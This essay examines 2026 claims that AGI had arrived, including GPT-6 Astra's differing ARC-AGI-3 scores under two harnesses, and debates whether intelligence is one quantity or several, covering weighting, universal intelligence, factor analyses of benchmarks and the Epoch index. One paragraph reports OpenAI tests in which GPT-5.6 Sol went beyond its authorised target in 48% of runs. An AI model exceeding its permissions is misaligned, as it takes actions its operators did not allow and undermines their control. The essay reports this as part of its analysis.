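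On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts this as his second such announcement of the year. In March he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents, and in August he told investors that the milestone was senseless because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. "AGI for certain tasks" leaves out generality, which the G was meant to add. Huang also had a financial interest in the claim, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

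The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester in turn accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but now pointed to ten tasks from a bet, several of which seemed to require superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable if Marcus treats those tasks as a minimum for AGI. But he and Miles Brundage had proposed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality, and a system could be general without producing evidence that strong.

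The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, took the claims more literally than Brockman or Huang had. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, including Turing's imitation game, a test in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and Nils Nilsson's employment test of whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. For Turing's game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried some of the other tests on Astra. The society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

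The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. An internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Astra formalised and checked it. Combining the best results from several models shows what a company can do, which may be more than any one of its systems can do.

OpenAI published little evidence on whether Astra met the company's own definition. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI reported no result on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. Astra did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's independent test of tasks from 44 occupations.

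### One model, two scores

Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to be the strongest evidence for the AGI claims. The benchmark is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. But ARC Prize also gave Astra a score of 62.7%. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers.

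In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other harness, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that they still fit. The first is a little like playing a long game with a notebook and no other memory of earlier turns. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, at these scores and approximate costs:

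| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,000 | 98.4% for $19,000 |

Extra reasoning helped Astra a great deal when it had to rely on its notes, but hardly at all when it kept its earlier reasoning. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

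Each score is reasonable for a different purpose. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models. The adapter is closer to how customers can use Astra and arguably fairer for comparing it with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. OpenAI had made a similar case in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after turning on the same two functions for GPT-5.6 Sol.

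Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain in one generation. The harness can also change which model seems to be ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in ARC Prize's December results, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with an adapter, but scored 70.3% in the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

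If AGI required 90% on this test, Astra would qualify with one set of surrounding software but not with the other. Anyone who gives a yes-or-no answer therefore has to say whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with its memory. Even a perfect score would not be enough under ARC Prize's definition, which covers any skill a human can learn. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it learned these games efficiently. That doesn't answer Bach's objection, because Astra had been trained on far more text than any person has read before it played.

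Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, has tried to keep the term "AGI" without setting a sharp threshold for it. He used the phrase "jagged AGI" for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in April 2025, and used it again in November 2026. "Jagged" means that a system's abilities are uneven compared with a person's. The phrase suits Astra, which nearly completed a set of extremely hard mathematics problems but couldn't get a robot to unscrew a bottle cap. But it loses much of what Legg's group wanted from the word "general", since a jagged system may fail at the next task somebody needs done.

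### Technology without a mind

Some researchers would rather drop the comparison with minds altogether. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that AI is better understood as a collection of services than as an entity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, a comparison that allows for large effects. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products and adopting them, and expect adoption to take decades because people have to reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners changed the buildings' layout. On this account, a jump in benchmark scores may come many years before any comparable change in the economy.

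Narayanan and Kapoor also regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control. OpenAI's tests cast some doubt on that comparison. The company gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The result for Astra suggests that engineers can correct the problem, as they have with other dangerous technologies. But an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, may look for a forbidden way to finish its job, and the people who run agents need to plan for that whether or not agents have minds.

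*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. If a language model belongs on this list, asking how close it is to a human mind is like asking the same about a library. The comparison explains why models know so much and why their makers need so much human writing better than it explains Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3. The games were new to Astra, and it described their rules in a shorthand it made up as it played. It may have learned how to invent a notation from human texts, but a library can't use its contents to win an unfamiliar game.

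Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal. They think the word creates an illusion of agreement, leads to vague experiments and hides choices about whose needs matter. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead, and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They reject the suggestion that AGI only needs a better definition, because they expect people to go on associating the word with utopias and disasters even if researchers define it carefully.

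The events of September 2026 support their first complaint, since Brockman and Huang could both announce AGI without defining it. Their claim that the goal damages research is harder to establish. Some of the companies that pursued AGI built the most broadly capable systems so far, but nobody knows what researchers would have built with the same money spread across many separate goals.

A defender of the term can also say that a vague goal can still give researchers a useful direction while they are far from reaching it. In 2001, AI programs fell far short on work, breadth and efficient learning, so researchers who aimed at any of these had reason to build something more general than a spam filter. By 2026 the three goals had begun to require different approaches. A company that wants its models to outperform office workers may train them on ever more examples of office work, while one that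 wants efficient learning would try to use fewer.

Describing AGI as a direction is also little help to anyone who needs to know whether it has been reached. Part of the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once depended on that question, but the companies have since replaced the AGI clause with a fixed term, 虎嗅网 reports.

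## Is intelligence one quantity or several?

When people say that an AI system is as intelligent as a person, they treat intelligence as an amount, like weight. Since the 1980s, a number of writers have objected that intelligence consists of several abilities with no natural total. Put together, their argument has three premises:

1. Abilities can vary separately, so a system may be strong in one and weak in another.
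2. Engineers build AI systems under different constraints from those that shaped the human brain, so AI and people will have different strengths and weaknesses.
3. No neutral set of weights turns a profile of abilities into one number.

If all three are true, "as intelligent as a human" has no unique meaning.

### Can abilities vary separately?

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Yampolskiy (2014) takes as the starting point for his own survey, *The Universe of Minds*. Two minds can differ in a space without either being higher, unlike on a ladder. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, compares designs with niches, which are sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. A newborn deer can soon run with the herd, while a human baby is helpless but may grow up to be a physicist.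 Which design is better depends on whether the requirement is to escape predators soon after birth or to understand physics as an adult.

Sloman also expected some differences between designs to be jumps rather than gradual changes. A system that only reacts to events can't compare possible actions before choosing one, and making it react faster doesn't bring it closer to planning. He thought arguing over the correct measure of performance was "just silly", because people with different goals need different measures.

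Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the best-known example of machines being strong in one ability and weak in another. Chess, which is hard for people, turned out to be much easier for computers than walking, which people find easy. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) explains that the things people find easy aren't necessarily simple. They feel easy because evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to do to survive. GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern, as it is far better at mathematics than at controlling a robot's grip.

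Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), expected a machine assembled from AI techniques to be "superhumanly accomplished in some ways, curiously inept in others". They were happy with that and, like Russell and Norvig, compared AI to flight. For centuries, inventors tried to make machines that flew like birds, and some attached beaks. The Wright brothers instead worked separately on lift, stability, steering and the ratio of power to weight. Aircraft can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. They saw no reason to call a good tax program a failure for being unlike a person, just as an airliner isn't considered a failure for being unlike a bird.

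They were right to expect machines to be better at some abilities than others, but less successful at guessing which would be hard. They suggested that human conversation might always be too subtle for computers, yet conversation is one of the things large language models do best.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the writer Kevin Kelly applied the argument to animals. He reasoned that if intelligence were a single dimension, people should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. Nobody has evidence for such a ranking, but this only weakly supports his view, because zoologists may lack a good test. His better evidence is that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, even though people are far better at most other mental tasks.

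An AI model can also do well on one task and worse on another that looks almost the same. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science, describes an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). In an arithmetic question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't affect the answer. Every model they tested did substantially worse on questions with irrelevant details like this one. Mitchell writes that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this isn't true of AI.

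The models in the Apple study are now old, and a current one may correctly solve the problem about small kiwis. But the study still shows that a heading such as "arithmetic" can hide large differences in performance, so even a profile of abilities may be too simple.

Even a pocket calculator shows that abilities can vary separately. These examples show the same, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Someone who believes in a single scale can accept all of them and reply that abilities usually rise together.

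### Do different constraints lead to different abilities?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists in surviving and feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen. Many people regard him as the greatest chess player of all time, but he is poor compared with computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. Some animals can also find their way by echolocation, which people can't do well.

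Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to this argument when it appeared in an online debate in December 2025. They said that a human brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. The two sides mean different things by "general". The reply is more useful for comparing people with AI, because what each can do in practice depends on its limits. A person has one body and one lifetime, while an AI company can give a model far more text than anyone could read and then run many copies of it.

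Eric Drexler, who had described AI as a collection of services in 2019, draws another distinction in *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, between learning and doing. People call children intelligent for what they can learn, and adults for what they can do. The two normally go together in people, though someone with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, may remain an expert while learning nothing. AI developers usually separate them. They train a model, test it, and then put copies to work. They can use data from those copies to train the next version. Drexler therefore regards intelligence as a resource that people can apply to many tasks, rather than a being.

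Drexler's distinction matters for comparisons with people, because a system may be able to do more than a person today and still learn new things more slowly. Learning and ability aren't completely separate, though, because a finished model can still learn something during use. Astra, for example, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them. Drexler also thought that independent AI agents would add surprisingly little value, since other ways of organising AI would work as well. Agents have since become popular, which suggests that customers disagree, though it doesn't prove that the alternatives would have been worse.

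Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no single method of learning is best for every problem. Suppose a program is given the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next one. If every possible sequence is equally likely, half of those that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method of guessing is right half the time. A method that looks for patterns does better than this on regular sequences but worse on irregular ones.

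The theorem is a weak argument against the general systems that companies are trying to build, because some sequences occur more often than others in the real world. Days follow nights, and most sentences follow some grammar. One system could be the best at every task people care about and still be consistent with the theorem, if it failed at countless patternless tasks that nobody will ever set.

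Goldfeder and colleagues also make a stronger, practical argument. Computing power is limited, and training a network on one task can make it worse at another if both need the same parameters. AlphaFold became extremely good at predicting protein shapes because its designers built it for that. But training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common. Astra's strong results on most of the robotics benchmarks show that a general model can compete with specialised ones.

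The paper allows for such cases by saying that a general system may specialise internally, for example by sending different queries to different parts of its network. That may well be true, but the user still has one system with many abilities, and the claim becomes hard to test because any success by a general system could count as hidden specialisation.

Different constraints make different profiles of abilities likely, but don't guarantee them. Language models learn mostly from human writing, and companies train them to do jobs that people do. Both make the models' abilities more like human ones.

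Goldfeder and colleagues suggest judging AI by how quickly it learns important new tasks. This would avoid a long checklist of skills, but a system might learn board games in an hour and need a year to learn plumbing. Somebody would still have to decide how much each task matters, and the paper leaves that question open.

### Turning a profile into one number

Suppose that two AI systems and a typical person have these scores out of 100 for three abilities:

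| | Mathematics | Handling objects | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| System B | 55 | 80 | 50 |
| Human reference | 70 | 70 | 70 |

System A is better than B at mathematics and planning but worse at handling objects. Each system beats the person at one thing and loses at the other two. Nobody dominates anybody, so the table alone doesn't put them in order. To get an order, we can multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

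total = *w*₁ × mathematics + *w*₂ × handling + *w*₃ × planning

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the totals are

A = (90 + 40 + 60) / 3 = 63.3

B = (55 + 80 + 50) / 3 = 61.7

so A is ahead. If handling objects has half the weight and the other two abilities have a quarter each, the totals are

A = 0.25 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 57.5

B = 0.25 × 55 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 66.25

and B is ahead. It doesn't take such a big change to reverse the order. If mathematics and planning share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A as soon as handling objects counts for more than 36%, which is only slightly more than a third.

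The person scores 70 with any weights and beats both systems in these two calculations. But an employer who needs mostly mathematics might use weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. System A would then score 79 and count as better than human, with the same abilities as before.

Even equal weights depend on how the examiners design the tests. If they mark handling objects out of 200, A gets 80 and B gets 160. A plain average then puts B ahead, by 88.3 to 76.7, although neither system has done anything differently. Splitting one ability into two tests also gives that ability more weight. Examiners could instead avoid weights and judge each system by its weakest ability, which would suit a job where any failure is a disaster. B would then win by 50 to 40.

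Economists know this problem from decision theory, where people must choose an action without knowing which situation they are in. Dominitz and Manski (2025) apply it to intelligence in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They say almost all researchers agree that the first step is to discard any action that another action dominates. After that, there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining actions but no single best one. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with a best rule are "rare and uninteresting".

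Some ways of weighting different abilities are still better than others, depending on the purpose. A company that wants a robot to unload lorries has an excellent reason to give most of the weight to handling objects, while a company that wants mathematical proofs will choose different weights.

### A weighting based on simplicity

Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter tried to find weights that don't depend on anyone's wishes. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed each round, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guesses how many will land heads up. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but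 an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

Their formula adds up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. Υ(π) is a weighted total like the one in the example with three abilities, except that infinitely many environments take the place of the abilities and a rule sets all the weights.

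The rule comes from Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next term is 58. People who answer 10 are relying on simplicity, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents for doing the same.

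The results are sensible in simple cases. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it only plays chess, and chess is complicated enough to have a small weight. A basic program that remembers which actions led to reward gets a higher score, since it can do slightly better than chance in a huge number of environments. Many people would agree that such a program is more general than Deep Blue, even if it is much less impressive.

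Legg and Hutter's measure places every agent on a single scale, but nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Nobody knows where "human level" falls on the scale either. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person's score may not be very high compared with those of some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

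Another difficulty, which matters more for the argument about weights, is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter have to choose a "reference machine", a general-purpose computer that can run any program. This is a little like choosing a programming language, since something that takes one line in one language may take twenty in another.

For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because a short translation program lets one machine run programs written for another. The shortest programs on the two machines then differ in length by at most the length of the translator. But universal intelligence uses length as an exponent when it weights environments, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

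This can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, and agent P earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent Q earns 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

| Reference machine | Program lengths | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 3 bits and 5 bits | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Second machine | 5 bits and 3 bits | 0.041 | 0.116 |

P is far more intelligent on the first machine and far less on the second. Legg and Hutter accepted that changing the machine could reorder the agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

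Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same reference machine. Suppose AIXI's first move is "left". Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where "left" leads to no reward from then on and any other move leads to the maximum reward forever. When the test uses that machine, the same agent scores close to zero. They also proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some machine gives it almost the highest score available.

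They call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one for a real test. But to exclude them, researchers need a definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter report that the best attempt to find one failed. Their result doesn't rule out that all sensible machines would rank agents in much the same order. Such agreement is most likely when one agent does better than another in nearly every simple environment, and then the exact weights matter little.

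Even with a sensible machine, the measure depends almost entirely on very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or fewer determine almost all of an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. In ordinary computer text, 100 bits is about a dozen characters. It's hard to see how such a short program could describe a hospital or a law court, so an agent could be hopeless in both and its score would barely drop.

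Dominitz and Manski reject giving simple environments more weight. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they note that people disagree about what "simple" means. Their objection is strong if the weights are supposed to describe the real world, but weaker if Occam's razor is only a practical rule, since learning from experience is impossible without some assumption about which patterns to expect. Even then, other people may have good reasons to choose a different rule.

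José Hernández-Orallo used similar mathematics to make a test that people can take, the C-Test. Test takers fill in missing letters in sequences. He graded each question by a version of complexity that includes running time, so that it can be calculated. "A, d, g, j" (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, while "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" (next letter d) has a complexity of 14. Every question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the others, which makes the choice of reference machine less important. The C-Test gives a well-defined scale of difficulty for one kind of problem, but no way to weigh finding patterns in letters against conversation or opening bottles. Hernández-Orallo's 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds* is about evaluating people, animals and machines.

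### The case for a single scale

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to make the idea of a single scale familiar. Its drawing, which Kelly criticises, shows intelligence as a line that runs from simple animals to geniuses and can continue beyond them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had used a similar line to argue that people exaggerate the differences in intelligence between humans. On a line that also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, he placed a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. An AI system might therefore take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and then pass through the rest very quickly.

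This argument requires distances as well as an order, so that the gap between two people can be small compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. Chess gives some reason to doubt that the human range is so narrow. Programs were competing with serious amateurs by 1975, but a computer didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997, so crossing just the top part of the human range in chess took 22 years. It may take far less time in other abilities, but then the width of the human range depends on the ability, which a single line can't show.

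Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on the drawing, however. He defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which covers many abilities. Showing that the line is too simple therefore doesn't rule out the possibility he warns about in the book.

Supporters of a single scale also have a good reply to the point that abilities can vary separately. Physical fitness consists of several abilities too, such as running, lifting and recovering from effort, and a marathon runner may be a poor weightlifter. But people who are good at one are often fairly good at the others, so a doctor can call one patient fitter than another without first deciding how much sprinting should count compared with press-ups. If the abilities involved in intelligence are also strongly correlated, most reasonable ways of weighting them will give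 nearly the same ranking, and a single number will be useful even though other weights would give a different number.

The comparison with physical fitness shows why listing exceptions can't settle the argument for several dimensions. But "fitter" works well partly because all human bodies have the same basic design. It would be strange to ask whether a horse is fitter than a gibbon, since the horse is much better at running and the gibbon at climbing. Similarly, a single scale may work well for comparing people with each other, or language models with each other, but badly for comparing a language model with a person. Finding out how strongly the abilities of AI systems rise together requires measurement.

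### When one system is better at everything

The two sides agree about one important case. Suppose that system C scores 95 for mathematics, 85 for handling objects and 75 for planning. The person still scores 70 for each, so C dominates the person. With any weights that aren't negative and add up to 1, C's lead is

25*w*₁ + 15*w*₂ + 5*w*₃

This must be between 5 and 25 points. C is definitely ahead, though people can argue about how far. Changing the marks on a test doesn't put the person ahead either, as long as better performance still gets a higher mark. C is superhuman at these three abilities whether intelligence is one quantity or several.

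Kelly therefore goes too far when he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. It has a clear meaning for system C, though not for A and B until somebody chooses weights. Kelly also makes a separate prediction about engineering, that no single system will be better than people at everything. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no one machine can beat an average person at every physical task. That is a fair warning about how hard such a system might be to build, but factories have had little reason to make a machine that can both lift a car and thread a needle. AI companies are spending heavily on systems that can do as many things as possible.

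Saying that a machine outperforms people at "everything" still requires a definite list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer can simulate, because for every agent some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. A person who always turned left would beat the most capable machine in a world that rewarded only left turns. Such worlds are not a practical concern, but someone still has to choose which tasks to include, and a list of all paid jobs would set a different standard from a list of school subjects.

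A system could also matter a great deal without beating people at every task. System A would be valuable to mathematicians even if it never learned to pick up a cup, and it could put some of them out of work. Someone who waited for a machine like C before calling AI superhuman would be consistent, but would overlook most of the changes that came before it.

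## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

If the model that is best at mathematics is usually also among the best at translation, law and programming, one number can describe AI models fairly well. Since 2023, researchers have checked whether this is so, using statistical methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. Their results bear on three claims that people often run together:

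- Scores on different tests correlate across models.
- A single cause drives all the scores.
- A model's strengths and weaknesses resemble a person's, so a model that reaches human level in one ability is close to it in the others.

There is strong evidence that scores correlate. But they could correlate just as strongly if both of the other claims were false.

### From correlations to factors

People with better verbal skills also tend to have better memories and do better on spatial puzzles. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move in perfect step, 0 if one tends neither to rise nor to fall as the other rises, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between people's scores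 on a wide range of mental tests.

Factor analysis is a way of finding out whether a few hidden variables could produce a whole table of correlations. The simplest version has one hidden variable, the general factor *g*:

score on a test = loading × *g* + whatever is specific to that test

The loading is a number that shows how strongly the test depends on *g*. Researchers first put all the tests on a common footing, by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. If the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Suppose that across a large group of models, mathematics and law correlate at 0.72, mathematics and translation at 0.63, and law and translation at 0.56. For mathematics,

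loading² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

so the loading is 0.9. That makes the loading 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 for law and 0.63/0.9 = 0.7 for translation. A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that goes with the factor. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, which average about 65%, so researchers would report that a general factor explains 65% of the variance. "Explains" is a technical word. It means that anyone who knew each model's *g* could predict that much of the variation in scores, whatever *g* turns out to be.

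Three tests provide only a weak check on whether a single factor explains the correlations between them, since one set of loadings can often reproduce all three correlations exactly. With twelve tests, just twelve loadings have to reproduce 66 correlations, so a single factor may fit badly.

Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted total of scores that varies most from model to model, then a second total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Because it doesn't set aside the variation specific to each test, it usually gives higher percentages than factor analysis. For the three tests above, the first component accounts for 76% of the variance, while the general factor accounts for 65%.

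### Three studies of early language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, a little above the human figure. Three factors fitted the scores best. The first covered comprehension, such as summarising news articles, and explained 33% of the variance. The second covered predicting the next word in different kinds of text (31%), and the third covered reasoning, including mathematics problems (17%). Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

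Twenty-nine models are very few for this kind of analysis, and 17 of them came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three factors also fitted the data rather poorly by the usual statistical standards. A second method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way. That makes the result more believable, although the second method used the same 29 models.

Ilić and Gignac had a far larger sample. In March 2024 they took the results of 3,862 models from a public leaderboard. Many were slightly altered copies, so they removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose twelve tests to represent four human abilities: reasoning about new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Every test correlated positively with the others, and the scores fitted a general factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability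 of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that an earlier study by Ilić found that a single factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards.

Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly a weighted average of all the scores. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, the third to programming, and the three together accounted for about 97%. If the eight sets of scores were unrelated and equally spread, any three components would account for only 37.5%. Ruan and colleagues could also use the pattern to predict accurately, from models weaker than GPT-3.5, how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a model to act as an agent.

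The three factors found in one study are compatible with the general factor found in another. Psychologists find both in people, whose broad abilities are distinct but correlated. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with next-word prediction at 0.43. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Only Burnell and colleagues included next-word prediction, and its correlation with reasoning was the weakest of the three, at 0.22. The study covered so few models that the true correlation could be zero.

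### Bigger models do better at almost everything

These studies show that the scores of early language models rose together. They don't show why. Here are four imaginary models:

| Model | Size | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 20 | 30 |
| B | Small | 30 | 20 |
| C | Large | 70 | 80 |
| D | Large | 80 | 70 |

Across all four models in the table, the mathematics and translation scores correlate at 0.92, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variance. The scores correlate because the large models are better at both tasks. Among models of the same size, whichever is better at mathematics is worse at translation, and nothing in the table suggests that being good at one helps with the other. A researcher who didn't know the models' sizes might conclude that mathematics and translation depend on one underlying ability.

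Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found something similar with real language models. Ordinary factor analysis of a large set of leaderboard results produced one dominant factor, which appeared to reflect model size. Psychologists don't have this problem when they test people, whose abilities can't be raised by adding parameters. Kearns then tried a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, each capability influences the test scores, and the scores can contain measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model fitted the data better. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the approach of Ruan and colleagues.

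Kearns's method requires knowing each model's size, so outsiders can't use it on leading commercial models whose makers keep that secret. But earlier studies support the same conclusion. Within each family of models, Ruan and colleagues' first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, all three factors correlated with model size, and comprehension had the strongest correlation, at 0.70. The largest model in that sample had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, a far greater difference in size than between any two human brains.

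This is also why the percentages can't be compared directly with human ones. A general factor explains about 40% to 50% of the variance in human test scores, but a figure of 80% for AI doesn't mean that language models' abilities are more unified than people's. A sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones will produce high correlations even if abilities are only loosely connected among models of the same size.

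Size could still be a single cause in a loose sense, since a larger training budget improves most scores. But a general factor of that kind would reflect a company's spending more than how its models work. Besides making models larger, companies collect better data, improve their training methods, and check new models on many abilities before releasing them. Newer cars are safer, faster and more economical than old ones for similar reasons, although no single part is responsible for all three.

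Better evidence about causes comes from changing one thing and seeing which abilities change. In Burnell and colleagues' data, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with higher reasoning scores and lower text prediction scores. Among the smallest OpenAI models, the tuned version scored −4.00 on text prediction and the untuned version −0.51, on a scale where 1 is about the usual spread between models. Their reasoning scores were almost identical. If one cause controlled all abilities, a change that lowered text prediction so much should have lowered reasoning too.

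Even in people, a general factor may have no single cause. Burnell and colleagues mention the theory that human test scores correlate because complicated tasks each need several abilities. Scores on two tests that both require memory and attention will correlate, even if memory and attention are only weakly related.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Correlated scores can still be useful to someone who doesn't care what causes them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166, relies on them to compare models that have taken different tests. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Each AI model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *S*, which is larger if scores rise more sharply with capability. The expected score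 is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*S* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2, then for a model with a capability of 160, *S* × (*C* − *D*) is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which gives a score of 73%. A model with a capability of 150 scores 27%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, the two models score 99.8% and 98.2%. The same ten-point difference in capability raises the score by 46 percentage points on the first benchmark but by less than two on the second, because the second is saturated.

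Epoch knows only the scores, so it uses a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. This works even though most models have scores on only some of the tests. Adding 20 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same, so the scale has no natural zero, and a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

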